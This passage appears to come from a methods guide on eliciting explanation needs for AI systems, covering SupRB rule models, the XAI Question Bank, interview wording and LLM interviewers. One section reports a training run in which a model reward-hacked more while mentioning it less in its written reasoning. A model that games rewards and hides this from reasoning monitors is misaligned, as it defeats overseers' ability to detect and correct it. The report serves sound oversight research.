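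Heider later found that the first implementation could not be improved enough for practical use, and in 2022 the group replaced it with what the dissertation calls an entirely new approach. The dissertation presents the new system as a response to the interviews. The interviews may have influenced it, but the group wanted small sets of readable rules well before it asked anyone at REHAU, so the good match between the answers and SupRB's design is weak evidence that either is right.

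In the 2022 experiments, SupRB's pool grew to 128 rules, four at a time over 32 rounds. After each round, the search that picks rules from the pool represented each candidate model as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every rule included, then combined and altered good candidates to produce new ones. Heider and colleagues scored candidates on error and number of rules with a formula of this form:

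score = (1 + α²) × A × C / (α² × A + C)

Here A measures accuracy and falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows, C measures compactness, and α determines how much compactness counts. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.3, A is e to the power of −2 times the error, and C is the share of the pool left out of the model. A model with 20 rules and an error of 0.140 would score about 0.762, and a model with 30 rules would reach the same score with an error of 0.136. With these settings, the search would accept ten more rules if they reduced the error by more than about 3%. SupRB thus penalises each added rule, whereas stakeholders A and D had asked for a limit.

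The 2022 comparison with XCSF, the larger rule learner described in the previous section, covered four public datasets. The table gives averages over 64 runs. The errors are mean squared errors on a standardised scale, on which a model that always predicts the average would score about 1. (The researchers also list errors in original units, but they seem to have multiplied by the standard deviation instead of its square, so the standardised figures are safer.)

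| Dataset | SupRB rules | XCSF rules | SupRB error | XCSF error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 2.65 | 2,253 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Airfoil noise | 26.42 | 962 | 0.190 | 0.115 |
| Concrete strength | 22.31 | 563 | 0.142 | 0.169 |
| Energy for cooling buildings | 12.81 | 1,029 | 0.029 | 0.039 |

On the cooling data, SupRB had the lower mean error, but only because a few very bad runs raised XCSF's mean. XCSF had the lower median error, 0.014 against 0.026. SupRB's results varied much less from run to run on three of the four datasets, which would matter to a plant that trains a model once and then relies on it.

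The average model exceeds A and D's limit on two datasets, airfoil noise and concrete. Both are highly non-linear, like the extruder, while the other two datasets are close to linear. The smallest of the 64 models had 19 rules for airfoil noise and 17 for concrete, so a limit of 20 can be met. But the experiment didn't impose such a limit, so it doesn't show how much one would reduce accuracy.

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023), in *SupRB in the context of rule-based machine learning methods*, tuned SupRB again on the same data and got models averaging 2.97, 32.67, 28.47 and 11.84 rules. The error for airfoil noise fell from 0.19 to 0.16. The concrete models gained about six rules, and their error stayed at 0.14. The number of rules evidently depends on tuning as well as on the problem, which is another reason to set an explicit limit if stakeholders need one.

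The same comparison included random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their error was 0.06 on airfoil noise and 0.09 on concrete, but the airfoil model contained 228 trees, too many for anyone to read in a reasonable time. Heider and colleagues consider SupRB's balance between size and error acceptable, but the interviewees all preferred transparency only if performance was practically equivalent. On the airfoil data, SupRB's squared error was more than twice the forest's, and C and D might well have called that substantially worse. The extruder could be easier or harder to predict, and finding out would require its own production data.

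### Reading a published rule

The rule for concrete strength discussed earlier gives a better idea of what a process engineer would have to read. SupRB scales every input to run from −1 to 1, so the coefficients are comparable. The three largest of the eight are for cement (2.38), blast furnace slag (2.29) and age (2.07). Water has a coefficient of −1.26, and the other four are between 0.60 and 0.71 in absolute value.

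An explanation that named only the three dominant inputs, cement, slag and age, would omit water, which also has a large effect. Going from the lowest to the highest water content that the rule covers lowers the predicted strength by about 2.5 standard deviations. The split into three dominant inputs and five smaller ones is therefore less close to what the interviewees asked for than it first appears.

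Heider and colleagues also give a worked case, a 56-day-old concrete with 190.3 kg of cement per cubic metre and no slag. The rule predicts a strength of 38.39 megapascals, and the measured value was 38.56. A calculation from the published ranges and coefficients shows that the three large inputs lower the prediction by about 5.2 standard deviations from the formula's constant term, and the five smaller ones raise it by about 1.4. A short text about the three large inputs would give the main reasons for this prediction, but a reader who tried to reconstruct the number from them alone would be far off.

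With 23 rules, the whole model is slightly above the limit for process engineers. Heider and colleagues do not report how many of the 23 match at once, the number that matters to operators, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the average. Training used three quarters of the dataset's 1,030 concrete mixes, or about 772. The 23 rules matched about 54 training cases each, or 1,246 matches in all, so an average case matched about 1.6 rules. That is well below four, but some cases could still match five or more.

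Some cases may also match no rule. SupRB then predicts the average of the training data and has no rule from which to generate the operator's two or three sentences. None of the seven questions covers what the software should tell her then.

In the dissertation, Heider tested limits of one to five rules per prediction, imposed during training. With a limit of one, the search often produced a model with only one rule. With a limit of three, the estimated increase in squared error was between 0.11 and 0.20 on the airfoil data, which is large given that the system's error on these data was 0.16 in the 2023 comparison. The increase on the power plant data was negligible. Choosing the permitted rules at random did less harm than expected. Heider suggests this may be because few rules match most cases anyway, which would fit the estimate above.

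Heider thinks the overall loss in accuracy is probably large enough to matter in practice, and adds that any gain in explainability "remains to be proven". The interviewees wanted few matching rules because they expected to understand them better, but the experiment measured only the effect on accuracy.

There seems to be no published account of SupRB running on a REHAU line. In 2023, Heider and colleagues still listed deployment with domain experts as an important next step. Heider's dissertation, defended in February 2025, leaves open how best to show a rule to a user, how to explain the way several rules combine, and whether users should be able to adjust the inputs to see what would change.

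### Did the study validate the questions?

Heider and colleagues conclude that the study "validated that the seven questions are useful" for determining stakeholders' requirements. This is fair in a modest sense. People with little or no knowledge of rule-based models could answer most of the questions after an introduction, their answers differed by role, and the researchers could turn some answers into restrictions on the model. Even the lack of interest in Q5 was useful, because it meant developers did not need to explain the training algorithm.

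Nobody built a finished system from the answers and checked whether it satisfied the people who gave them. The researchers also did not compare the template with another set of questions or with an ordinary conversation about the job. Such a comparison would matter because the most surprising result, that process engineers wanted to use the model to improve the process, does not correspond to any of the seven questions. It came up in answers about explanations and about the form of conclusions. An interviewer who had asked a process engineer "What would you do with this model?" might have learned it sooner.

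It is also hard to tell how much the answers changed what the researchers would have built. They favoured readable rules before the interviews at REHAU and ended up with ranges, linear formulas and small rule sets. Heider, the lead developer of SupRB, conducted interviews for the study, and the examples on the slides were rules. Some follow-up questions also drew on the director's answers. He had suggested that two or three coefficients should stand out, and A and D later said three or four. If a follow-up question put the idea to them, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had raised it themselves.

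Heider and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion. They say it remains to be seen whether a system based on these answers would meet every requirement, since people may not have voiced them all. Operators' requirements are the most likely to be missing, because no current operator took part in the main interviews, even though the assistant was meant mainly for operators.

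## Which questions work when the model is not made of rules?

Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, contain no if-then rules. A team building one can still use Q1, Q2 and Q7 of the template, but Q3 to Q6 are about the size and form of a rule set, so the answers would not apply to a neural network.

A team could try to keep these questions by training a small rule-based model to imitate the network and asking about the imitation. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, list this technique but caution that a simple approximation may not cover every case. Heider and colleagues report a similar reservation from Interviewee C, the head of REHAU's data lab, who thought the value of such explanations to other roles would depend on how closely the imitation matched the original. A limit of 20 rules would also apply only to the imitation, leaving the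 network that makes the predictions as complicated as before.

### Starting from users' questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller treat an explanation as the answer to a question, so they express users' needs as questions users might ask. Their XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank sorts these into nine types. The researchers first surveyed existing techniques for explaining models and worked out which questions each could answer. They took four types (how, why, why not and what if) from earlier research on software that adapts to its surroundings. They added "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different prediction?) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the prediction?). The other three types concern the training data, the output and the model's performance.

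They tested the list in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Each participant first listed the questions that users of their product asked, then went through cards showing the prepared types. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 (73%) fitted the nine types. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because those questions were specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. They grouped the remaining 24 into five further forms under the heading "others".

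The participants were designers describing their users, so the question bank has the same weakness as REHAU's evidence about operators. The method also favours questions that existing techniques can answer. Liao and her co-authors intended this, because they wanted to know how designers could use those techniques. It makes the question bank practical, but the 73% measures how well the question types fit designers' recollections, and users might have raised other things.

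The interviews were more informative than the template about why people ask for explanations. One designer worked on a tool that warned supply-chain managers about late deliveries. A manager could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick call might fix a smaller problem. The "why" question matters here because the answer determines what the manager does next, and none of Q1 to Q7 covers that.

### From a question to a technique

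In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a four-step procedure. Designers collect questions from users, sort and prioritize them, work with engineers to match the chosen question types to techniques, and then repeatedly design and test the result.

They demonstrated it on a neural network that predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses took part, four from the company and five from the hospital. The interviewers first discussed how participants assessed risk and what an AI system might do for them. They then asked, "Imagine using such an AI system, what do you want to understand about it?" They also asked what the system should answer when it displayed a patient's risk, and what participants would need to know to feel comfortable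 using it. They followed up by asking why each participant wanted to know and what a good answer would look like.

The nine participants asked 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The one who asked twelve, or 22% of the total, worked for the company and had extensive experience with AI. She apparently asked more because she knew what there was to ask about. This is a problem for the second step, where the researchers suggest that a team can set priorities by counting questions. Counting people instead would avoid some of this bias.

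The same participant asked whether she could adjust a patient's care. Liao and colleagues classify this as a "how to be that" question, for which their guide suggests techniques that find which input changes would change the model's prediction. But she wanted to reduce the patient's risk, and these techniques only find what would reduce the model's estimate of it. Suppose the model predicts a higher risk of hospital admission for patients with many recent appointments. Cancelling appointments would lower the estimate without making anyone healthier. The follow-up question about her reasons is therefore essential, because her first question could be about reducing either the risk or the estimate.

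### A refused loan

A loan refusal shows more clearly what each of the two approaches reveals. Suppose a lender uses a neural network to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and refuses anyone above 10%. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, already pays €600 a month on other debts, has been in her job for eight months and asks to borrow €12,000. The network estimates 14%, so the lender refuses. Nobody can read the reason from the network, but the lender can run it again with different inputs.

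The table uses the nine types and invented answers. The last column follows the guide by Liao and colleagues.

| Type | What she might ask | A possible answer | How the lender gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | What do you look at in general? | Mainly income, debt payments, time in the job and loan size | Estimate each input's effect across many cases |
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | Your debt payments and short time in the job raised the estimate most | Estimate each input's effect in her case, or show similar cases |
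| Why not | Why did my colleague on the same salary get a loan? | Your colleague pays €250 a month on other debts | Compare her with approved applicants |
| What if | What if I asked for €10,000? | The estimate would be 12%, still a refusal | Change one input and run the model again |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Debt payments of €400 a month would lower the estimate to 9% | Search for small changes that alter the decision |
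| How to still be this | (From an approved applicant) How much more could I borrow? | Up to €14,000 | Search for the range that leaves the decision unchanged |
| Performance | How often are you wrong? | Estimates for past borrowers were usually close | Compare estimates with repayments |
| Data | Whose records did you use? | Loans that we granted over five years | Document the training data |
| Output | What does 14% mean, and does anyone check it? | It is the estimated chance of default, and a loan officer can overrule it | Describe the output and how staff use it |

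The answer about performance leaves out how often the lender refuses someone wrongly, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A team should notice this kind of gap before it promises an answer.

Q3 to Q6 need rewording before an applicant can answer them:

- Q3 becomes "How many reasons can the letter give before it is too long?"
- Q4 becomes "How complicated can the description of your circumstances be before you lose track?"
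- Q5 becomes "How much does it matter why the limit is 10%?"
- Q6 becomes "How complicated can the account of each factor's effect be?"

She might reply that she wants at most three reasons, in ordinary words, with one figure for each. This would help whoever writes the letter, and an interviewer using the question bank would not have learned it without further probing. However, she could answer all four questions without mentioning that she plans to apply again next month, a plan that asking "How to be that" brings out at once.

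The reworded Q5 does better than the original did at REHAU, where nobody running the machine cared why a rule's boundary lay where it did. That kind of boundary comes from training, but the lender's managers chose the 10% limit. They could have chosen 15%, and an applicant at 14% has good reason to ask why they didn't. The nearest type in the question bank is "how", which is mainly about the model's logic and could easily miss a decision that managers made outside the model.

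The answers to Q3, Q4 and Q6 also have a different effect here. In a rule-based model, a limit of three rules per prediction changes how the software calculates. For the lender's network, a limit of three reasons shortens the letter, but the network still uses every input. A simple figure in answer to Q6 also leaves the network unchanged and describes only part of its behaviour. Between payments of €600 and €400, each €100 reduction lowers the estimate by 2.5 percentage points on average, but the effect could be quite different for someone who pays €200. Interviewers should tell stakeholders who ask for simplicity whether they will get a simpler model or a less complete account of a complicated one.

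### What people added when they used or judged a system

In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) checked the question bank against what people said while using an AI tool. They watched 12 art historians use imgs.ai, which finds visually similar images in museum collections, for about 25 minutes each. The art historians searched for images for their own research and thought aloud, without being prompted to talk about explanations. Three researchers then compared the transcripts with the question bank's 49 questions and added new questions where none fitted.

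They added 11 questions. Some were about the screen, such as what a button does or whether users can upload their own pictures. Others were about the results: which museum a painting came from, how many images the system could recommend, and why it showed certain images before the user had done anything. Participants also wanted to know whether the system learned from their searches and who was responsible for it.

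Sipos and colleagues count usability as part of what users need explained, and they argue that a need is real whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. This seems right for elicitation, since the team can decide later whether a confusing button needs an explanation or a better label. The question bank's wording caused a more practical problem. The researchers often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and they found terms such as "top rules" unclear. They recommend that a team agree on definitions for its own system before using the list. Their definitions are a start, though they had not yet tested them on anyone else.

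In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied people with more to lose from a bad recommendation than art historians choosing images. The 24 participants came from a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees live. Each heard about either software that predicts employment prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for older people, and had to decide whether its owners should adopt it. For 15 minutes, participants could ask whatever they liked, and the lead author answered aloud. For another 15 minutes, they could also use the question bank.

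People who saw high risks in a system asked about the intentions behind its use, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. The refused applicant might want to know why the lender uses software for this decision at all, but neither the nine types nor the reworded Q3 to Q6 would prompt her to ask. Schmude and colleagues produced an extended list for people without technical knowledge, covering data and the system's context, use and specifications.

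Their procedure has another advantage over a list of cards, because each answer can prompt a better question. But the results then also depend on how the researcher answers. Participants became more confident after the explanations, but some had difficulty judging their own understanding or tried to leave the understanding to someone else. So a lack of further questions doesn't necessarily mean that the person has understood.

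### Asking about earlier systems

All of these methods present a particular system, real or imagined. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) instead asked 18 professionals about systems they already knew. They used the answers to compile the Stakeholder Playbook, a guide for developers to what people in different roles want explained. The participants had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and included former military personnel, government scientists and private consultants. All had postgraduate degrees.

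Hoffman and colleagues call their method a structured cognitive interview. It draws on cognitive task analysis, which studies the mental demands of a job. It also has seven prepared questions:

1. Does your organisation use any AI systems?
2. Do you rely on one in your own job?
3. How did someone explain to you how it works?
4. Do you want to know more in order to use such systems better?
5. What do you feel you need to know about an AI system?
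6. What do you need to know to carry out your responsibilities properly?
7. Have you had experiences where more knowledge would have helped?

(The wording here is a paraphrase.) Interviewers adapted some questions to the person's role and asked for details whenever someone mentioned a particular experience, so the interviews were semi-structured in the sense used here. The interviews lasted between 15 and 50 minutes and averaged 23.

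None of the questions depends on the type of model. The third and seventh are probably the most useful because they ask about things that have happened. Someone who has struggled with a scheduling system can describe what went wrong, but Q3 leaves most people guessing. The fifth is much weaker because it gives people no task to think about, and the sixth covers the same ground with a better prompt.

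The answers went beyond the kinds of explanation in the question bank. Participants wanted to try a system on unusual cases and see where it failed. They wanted to know what data it had learned from, and they wanted to talk to the engineers who built it. The Playbook therefore lists requirements for access to information and people as well as wishes for explanations. It also lists cautions for whoever does the explaining. (Only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got.)

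A development team should not rely on these seven questions alone. It may learn little about a new loan system from people's memories of a military planning tool, and people who have never used AI would have almost nothing to report. Hoffman and colleagues also told participants beforehand that people sometimes call AI systems "black boxes", and mentioned trust. All but one participant later raised trust, which the researchers attribute partly to these instructions.

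### Questions for language models and agents

The question bank and its accompanying guide mainly concern supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict a score or category. A language model may instead produce a page containing twenty claims, and a user can ask "why" about each of them. An agent, which is a language model that can operate other software, also takes actions that a user may need to know about even if its final answer is correct.

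Suppose the lender gives an agent the applicant's file. It reads her payslips, emails her employer, updates her record and drafts the refusal. A loan officer who has to sign the letter will have questions such as these:

- Which document did the income figure come from, and does the document support it?
- What did the agent do, and in what order?
- Who allowed it to contact the employer?
- Which steps should have waited for a person's approval, and which can the officer still undo?

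The first question has a counterpart in the art historians' questions about where a painting came from. Their questions about responsibility and about whether the system learns from its users also carry over easily. Sipos and colleagues illustrate the question about learning with a chatbot user who asks whether the developers will train on the conversation. But the question about permission has no close match. The art historians asked what the tool could do, whereas the loan officer also needs to know what the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent with access to an email account can write to an employer even if nobody intended it to.

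Some users ask to read the model's reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Massive Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user objected when summaries replaced the full steps. The user had relied on the steps to find and correct the model's misreadings of requests, and believed they showed "what it truly thinks". That belief may be false, but catching misunderstandings early is a practical need, although one complaint can't show how many users want to read the steps.

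### When readable reasons leave something out

A team could turn that wish into a requirement that the model give its reasons in readable text, but the model could meet it with text that omits part of what it did. A training run at Google shows how this can happen. Developers train such models by rewarding successful work, and a model can learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. In Google's run, the training put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning.

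Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the description of the run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks increased at the same rate as the signs, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

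The run was small and not part of any production model, so a lender can't use the percentages to estimate how often its own agent would omit something. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google treats the comparison as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

The same thing could happen to a team with good intentions. If stakeholders dislike reasoning that mentions guesses or skipped checks, and developers train the model to please them, the reasoning may read better while the work stays the same or gets worse. Readers' ratings would not reveal this. The nurses in Bersani and colleagues' hospital example could rate an explanation 4 out of 5 with no way to notice what it left out.

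For an agent, asking "what did it do?" separately from "why?" partly solves the problem. Ordinary software can record each email, file change and search as it happens, without relying on the model to report them. The loan officer's requirement might then be that, before an officer signs a refusal, the system must list every document the agent opened and every message it sent, using a log that the agent cannot edit. A tester can check the list against the mail server's records.

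No such log exists for the reasons. The lender can test a stated reason by changing an input and running the model again, as with the €400 debt payments. If the agent's letter gives the applicant's debts as a reason but lower debts never change the result, something is wrong with the letter. A letter that passes this test may still be incomplete. An interviewer can explain this to the loan officer and ask what she would need to see if the written reasons turned out to be incomplete. She may well ask for the payslips and the log.

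## How should the questions be worded and ordered?

If an interviewer asks the loan officer whether she would also like a chart of the factors behind each refusal, she will probably say yes. The interviewer hasn't mentioned how long a chart takes to read, or the forty other letters she has to sign that day. Her answer becomes a requirement, and somebody builds a chart she may never open.

### People say yes when it costs nothing

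Researchers suggest two causes of this "why-not mentality". Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, say that the offer seems to have no downside. Deters, Droste and Schneider (2024), in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, add that people tend to confirm what the person asking seems to assume. An interviewer can address the first cause by stating a downside, and the second by not revealing that the team hopes for a yes.

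Q1 of the template, "To what extent does a stakeholder request explanations?", already takes for granted that stakeholders request them. A blunter version would be:

- **Poor:** "Would you like an explanation when the software recommends a new screw speed?"
- **Better:** "When did a recommendation last surprise you, and what did you do about it?"

The operator might reply that she looked at the pressure gauge, saw nothing odd and carried on. Then the software may only need to show the pressure next to its recommendation. If she can't remember being surprised, that is useful to know too. The team can ask the question before the assistant exists, because REHAU's operators already get recommendations from the troubleshooting tool and from each other.

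Surprise is a good thing to ask about because it often makes people want an explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) cites research suggesting that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. They usually also have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), users asked 168 questions about plans that software had made, and 89.9% were "why" questions that implied a comparison. Most often they asked why the plan included some action, without saying what they would have done instead.

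An operator who asks "Why 42 rpm?" may mean "Why not leave it at 45?" or "Why not lower the temperature?" These need different answers, so the interviewer has to ask, "What did you expect?" One designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues had this problem with a tool that gave "boot cut" as the reason a garment would not sell. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold any better.

If a team has to ask about a particular feature, it can include the drawback in the question: "The reasons would cover the pressure display until you closed them. Would you open them in the middle of a shift?"

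### People guess about software they have not used

Stakeholders can't simply say yes to an open question, but they can only guess which explanations they would want from a future system. People judge imagined situations less accurately than real ones, which researchers call hypothetical bias. Deters, Droste and Schneider point out that people typically need explanations when software confuses or frustrates them, and consider it unreasonable to expect anyone to predict where a future system will do so.

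The usual remedy is to ask about the past. In critical-incident questioning, the interviewer asks about one real event, including what led up to it, what the person did and how it turned out. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey that used a similar method. Each of 84 people named the three programs they had used most recently, then wrote about what had frustrated or confused them and what questions they had. The researchers avoided asking whether people wanted explanations in specific cases, because earlier studies had found that such questions encourage people to agree.

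The answers contained 315 needs. Half concerned how to operate the software, find something in it or learn to use it, and only 15 (about 5%) concerned an algorithm or its output. Most of the programs were everyday ones such as messengers and e-mail, so the proportions are weak evidence about an extruder. But they suggest that an interviewer who starts with the algorithm may miss most of what troubles people.

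Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues asked 66 people what they had done and felt each time they needed an explanation. More than half of the 156 behaviours participants described were interruptions to their work, such as going back and forth between screens or cancelling a purchase. These interruptions make useful prompts, since a person may remember giving up on a task without having thought of it as a need for an explanation.

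For software that will one day run the machine by itself, the interviewer can look for a past situation that resembles the future one:

- **Poor:** "What explanations would you want if the software set the extruder by itself?"
- **Better:** "Tell me about the last time you took over a line that someone else had set up. What did you check first, and what did you have to ask?"

Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues warn that some participants may have forgotten or simplified what happened, and that events that come to mind easily may crowd out others. Asking for the most recent case instead of the worst slightly reduces the second problem. The comparison with a colleague's settings also has limits, because the operator can question a colleague in ways the software may not allow.

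### Terms and examples steer the answer

Q7 asks what information stakeholders request about "the training process". An operator may well think of a course for new staff. Plainer words would help, but a question can be free of jargon and still be about something the person has never considered. It is easier to start from a judgement she makes every week:

- **Poor:** "What would you like to know about the training data?"
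- **Better:** "When a colleague suggests a setting, what makes you trust it or doubt it?"

If she says she would first ask which line the colleague works on, the interviewer can explain that the software learns from past runs and ask whether it matters which line those runs came from.

Words such as "detailed" cause a similar difficulty, because one person's detail is another's summary. Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, avoided them in a survey of 40 German dairy farmers. The farmers read an imaginary assessment, for example that a cow had an infected udder, and chose among five written explanations of different depth. The order was random, so that no version gained from always coming first or last. At REHAU, the equivalent would be:

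- **Poor:** "How much detail would you like?"
- **Better:** "Here are five versions of the message, and one of them gives no reasons. Which would you use while the line is running?"

The cards also show some of the effort each version requires, since anyone can see that the longest takes longest to read. However, people can choose only from the versions they are shown. *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* reports that people's preferences differed between multiple-choice and free-text answers, especially when the system's output was not what they had expected. An interviewer should therefore let people describe a good explanation in their own words before showing them any cards. REHAU's example rules should also be held back at first, since interviewees had to see them before Q3 but not before Q1.

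### Should a list of needs come first or last?

A taxonomy of explanation needs lists the kinds of things people may want explained. Showing it to people can remind them of needs they would have forgotten, or suggest needs they didn't have. In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) tested when to show the taxonomy from the 2024 survey of everyday software. Its five main categories are interaction, system behaviour, domain knowledge, privacy and security, and the user interface.

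The study took place at a large German IT consulting company whose staff used web-based personnel software. It included two focus groups of six people, 18 individual interviews and an online survey with 188 usable answers. In the interviews and focus groups, participants first had three minutes to use the software and heard a short introduction to explainability. One focus group and nine interviewees then worked with the taxonomy from the start. The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey began with open questions and saw the taxonomy afterwards.

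The table shows the number of distinct needs, with the number per person-hour in brackets. Person-hours include the interviewer's or moderator's time during the session, but not time spent preparing the study or analysing the answers.

| Method | Open questions only | Same people, after the taxonomy | Other people, taxonomy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews (9 + 9 people) | 96 (12.7) | 133 (11.5) | 105 (10.1) |
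| Focus groups (6 + 6 people) | 19 (5.9) | 27 (4.5) | 23 (3.6) |
| Survey (188 people) | 327 (9.2) | 364 (9.3) | Not tried |

(Obaidi and colleagues print these rates in hours-and-minutes form, so 12.7 appears as 12:42. Their text also credits the top rate to the interviewees who saw the taxonomy first, although their own table gives it to open questions alone.)

Obaidi and colleagues conclude that interviewers should begin with open questions and introduce the taxonomy later, because showing it too early may limit what people think of. The data support this conclusion, but less strongly than they appear to.

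The 133 needs include the 96 from the open questions, so the relevant comparison is 133 with 105. The group that saw the taxonomy later produced 28 more needs, about three more per person. With nine people in each group and no statistical test, a couple of talkative interviewees could account for much of the difference.

The group that saw the taxonomy later also had more time. According to the study's table, their interviews took 12% more person-hours. At the other group's rate, the extra time would have produced about 12 of the 28 additional needs. The study's text gives different interview lengths, averaging just under 16 minutes for this group and just under 12 for the group that saw the taxonomy first. By those figures, the taxonomy-first group produced slightly more needs per minute (0.98 against 0.93). So it isn't clear that showing the taxonomy later made the interviews more productive.

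Showing the taxonomy later also gave people a second chance to answer. Between the two rounds, the interviewers asked follow-up questions that the other group heard only at the end. Perhaps "Can you think of anything else?" would have worked as well as the taxonomy. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that got a second round without the taxonomy.

A higher count of needs doesn't show that anyone would use the explanations, and the study's counts have other limits. One requirements engineer sorted the needs, consulting a second only in cases of doubt, and nobody measured how closely two people would have agreed (the section on coding discusses this). The software was for personnel administration and was not chiefly an AI system. Of the 133 needs, 16 were about missing features, which a team may have to build instead of explain. People added 37 needs after seeing a list of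 possible explanations, and they may have named some of these only because asking took no effort.

The taxonomy did bring out privacy and security needs that open questions had missed. The nine interviewees who started with open questions named no such needs until they saw the taxonomy, and then they named three. The group that saw it first also named three. This is a good reason to use a list at some point, at least where the software handles personal data. Using the taxonomy was slower, though. The 37 additional needs took about four person-hours, or roughly nine per hour.

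Open questions should still come first, mainly because once an operator has seen the list, nobody can find out what she would have said without it. This reason doesn't depend on the counts. An interviewer who shows the list later can record both sets of answers separately.

### Why add a survey?

Obaidi and colleagues recommend combining interviews with a survey if a company has the resources. Interviews with the later taxonomy produced nearly 15 distinct needs per person, compared with about two in the survey, but the survey reached far more people and found more needs overall. With that taxonomy, 105 needs came up only in interviews, 336 only in the survey, and just 25 in both.

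The small overlap is a fair argument for using both methods, though it may partly reflect how finely the engineer distinguished one need from another. It could also mean that both methods missed many needs.

About a fifth of the needs in the survey were repeats, and people mentioned the most common one 17 times. These repeats, which Obaidi and colleagues treat as redundancy, are useful to a team deciding what to build, because four interviews can't show whether a need is common. It makes sense to discover needs in interviews and then use a survey to see how many people share them. The survey should ask "Did this happen to you in the past month?" rather than "Would you like this explained?", because it is too easy to say yes to the second question.

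It should also be short. Of the 895 people who opened the survey, only 277 finished it, and many left after the questions about their use of the software or the introduction to explainability. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested.

### Can a language model ask the questions?

A language model can interview many people at once, and researchers have begun to measure how well it does so. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a person or a small language model about asking for help with their studies. The researchers wrote the main questions, and the model could only rephrase them and add follow-ups.

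The model asked an average of 31 questions per interview and the human interviewers asked 14, partly because people needed about 39 seconds to write each question and the model needed three. Students wrote 65% more text for the model. Two coders rated how specific the answers were from 1 to 5, and the answers averaged 3.6 for the model and 3.8 for the human interviewers. With so few students, the study can't rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students who talked to the model skipped questions, and none of the other 21 did. The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and typing probably put them at a disadvantage.

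More text is useful only if the questions don't supply the answers. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, conduct 33 requirements interviews with students who played the owner of a salon or a ski resort. With the better of two sets of instructions, the model fully uncovered 61% of the requirements in the students' briefing and partly uncovered another 13%. But it also asked whether the stakeholder would like extras such as appointment reminders or a loyalty programme, again offering features the stakeholder could accept without giving anything up. When one student wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking, the model wrote the steps itself, and an analyst reading the transcript might easily mistake them for the stakeholder's wishes.

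*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which seven models interviewed a simulated user about 101 websites. The user's first request left out many details, and the best model uncovered 32% of them. The models found almost none of the preferences about visual style. Newer models may well do better, but preferences that people don't think to mention are a large part of what an interview about explanations has to find.

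None of these studies was about explanation needs. For now, a team could reasonably let a model collect accounts of past incidents from many operators, using fixed main questions as Guven and colleagues did. The team could also have a model suggest follow-ups to a human interviewer. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), questions written by GPT-4o were no worse than human ones in clarity, relevance and informativeness, and were better when the model worked from a list of common interviewer mistakes.

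### An order for a 45-minute interview

The following schedule takes as long as the interviews Heider and colleagues held at REHAU, but it covers one person in only one role. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so a team should try it on one or two people first.

| Minutes | Part | What the interviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | The job | "What did you do on your last shift?" |
| 4–16 | Two past incidents | "When did a recommendation last surprise you? What did you expect? What did you do? What did you need to know?" |
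| 16–24 | One case with the planned software | "The screen recommends 42 rpm. What do you do next? What, if anything, would you check?" |
| 24–30 | The list of needs | "Does anything here remind you of something that has happened to you?" |
| 30–37 | Sample explanations, in shuffled order | "Which would you use while the line is running? What would you do with it?" |
| 37–42 | Questions for the role | For a process engineer, Q3, Q4 and Q6 with rules to try out; for an operator, where the software's knowledge comes from |
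| 42–45 | Summary and priorities | "Have I understood you correctly? If the screen had room for only one of these, which would you keep? Who else should we ask?" |

The questions move from events to opinions. Guven and colleagues similarly ordered their interview guide from concrete experiences to general reflections, which they describe as good practice. The closing summary and the discussion of existing tools follow interviewing guidelines that Korn and colleagues included in one version of their instructions. They also found in testing that several questions at once overwhelmed people, so the interviewer should ask the questions in each row one at a time.

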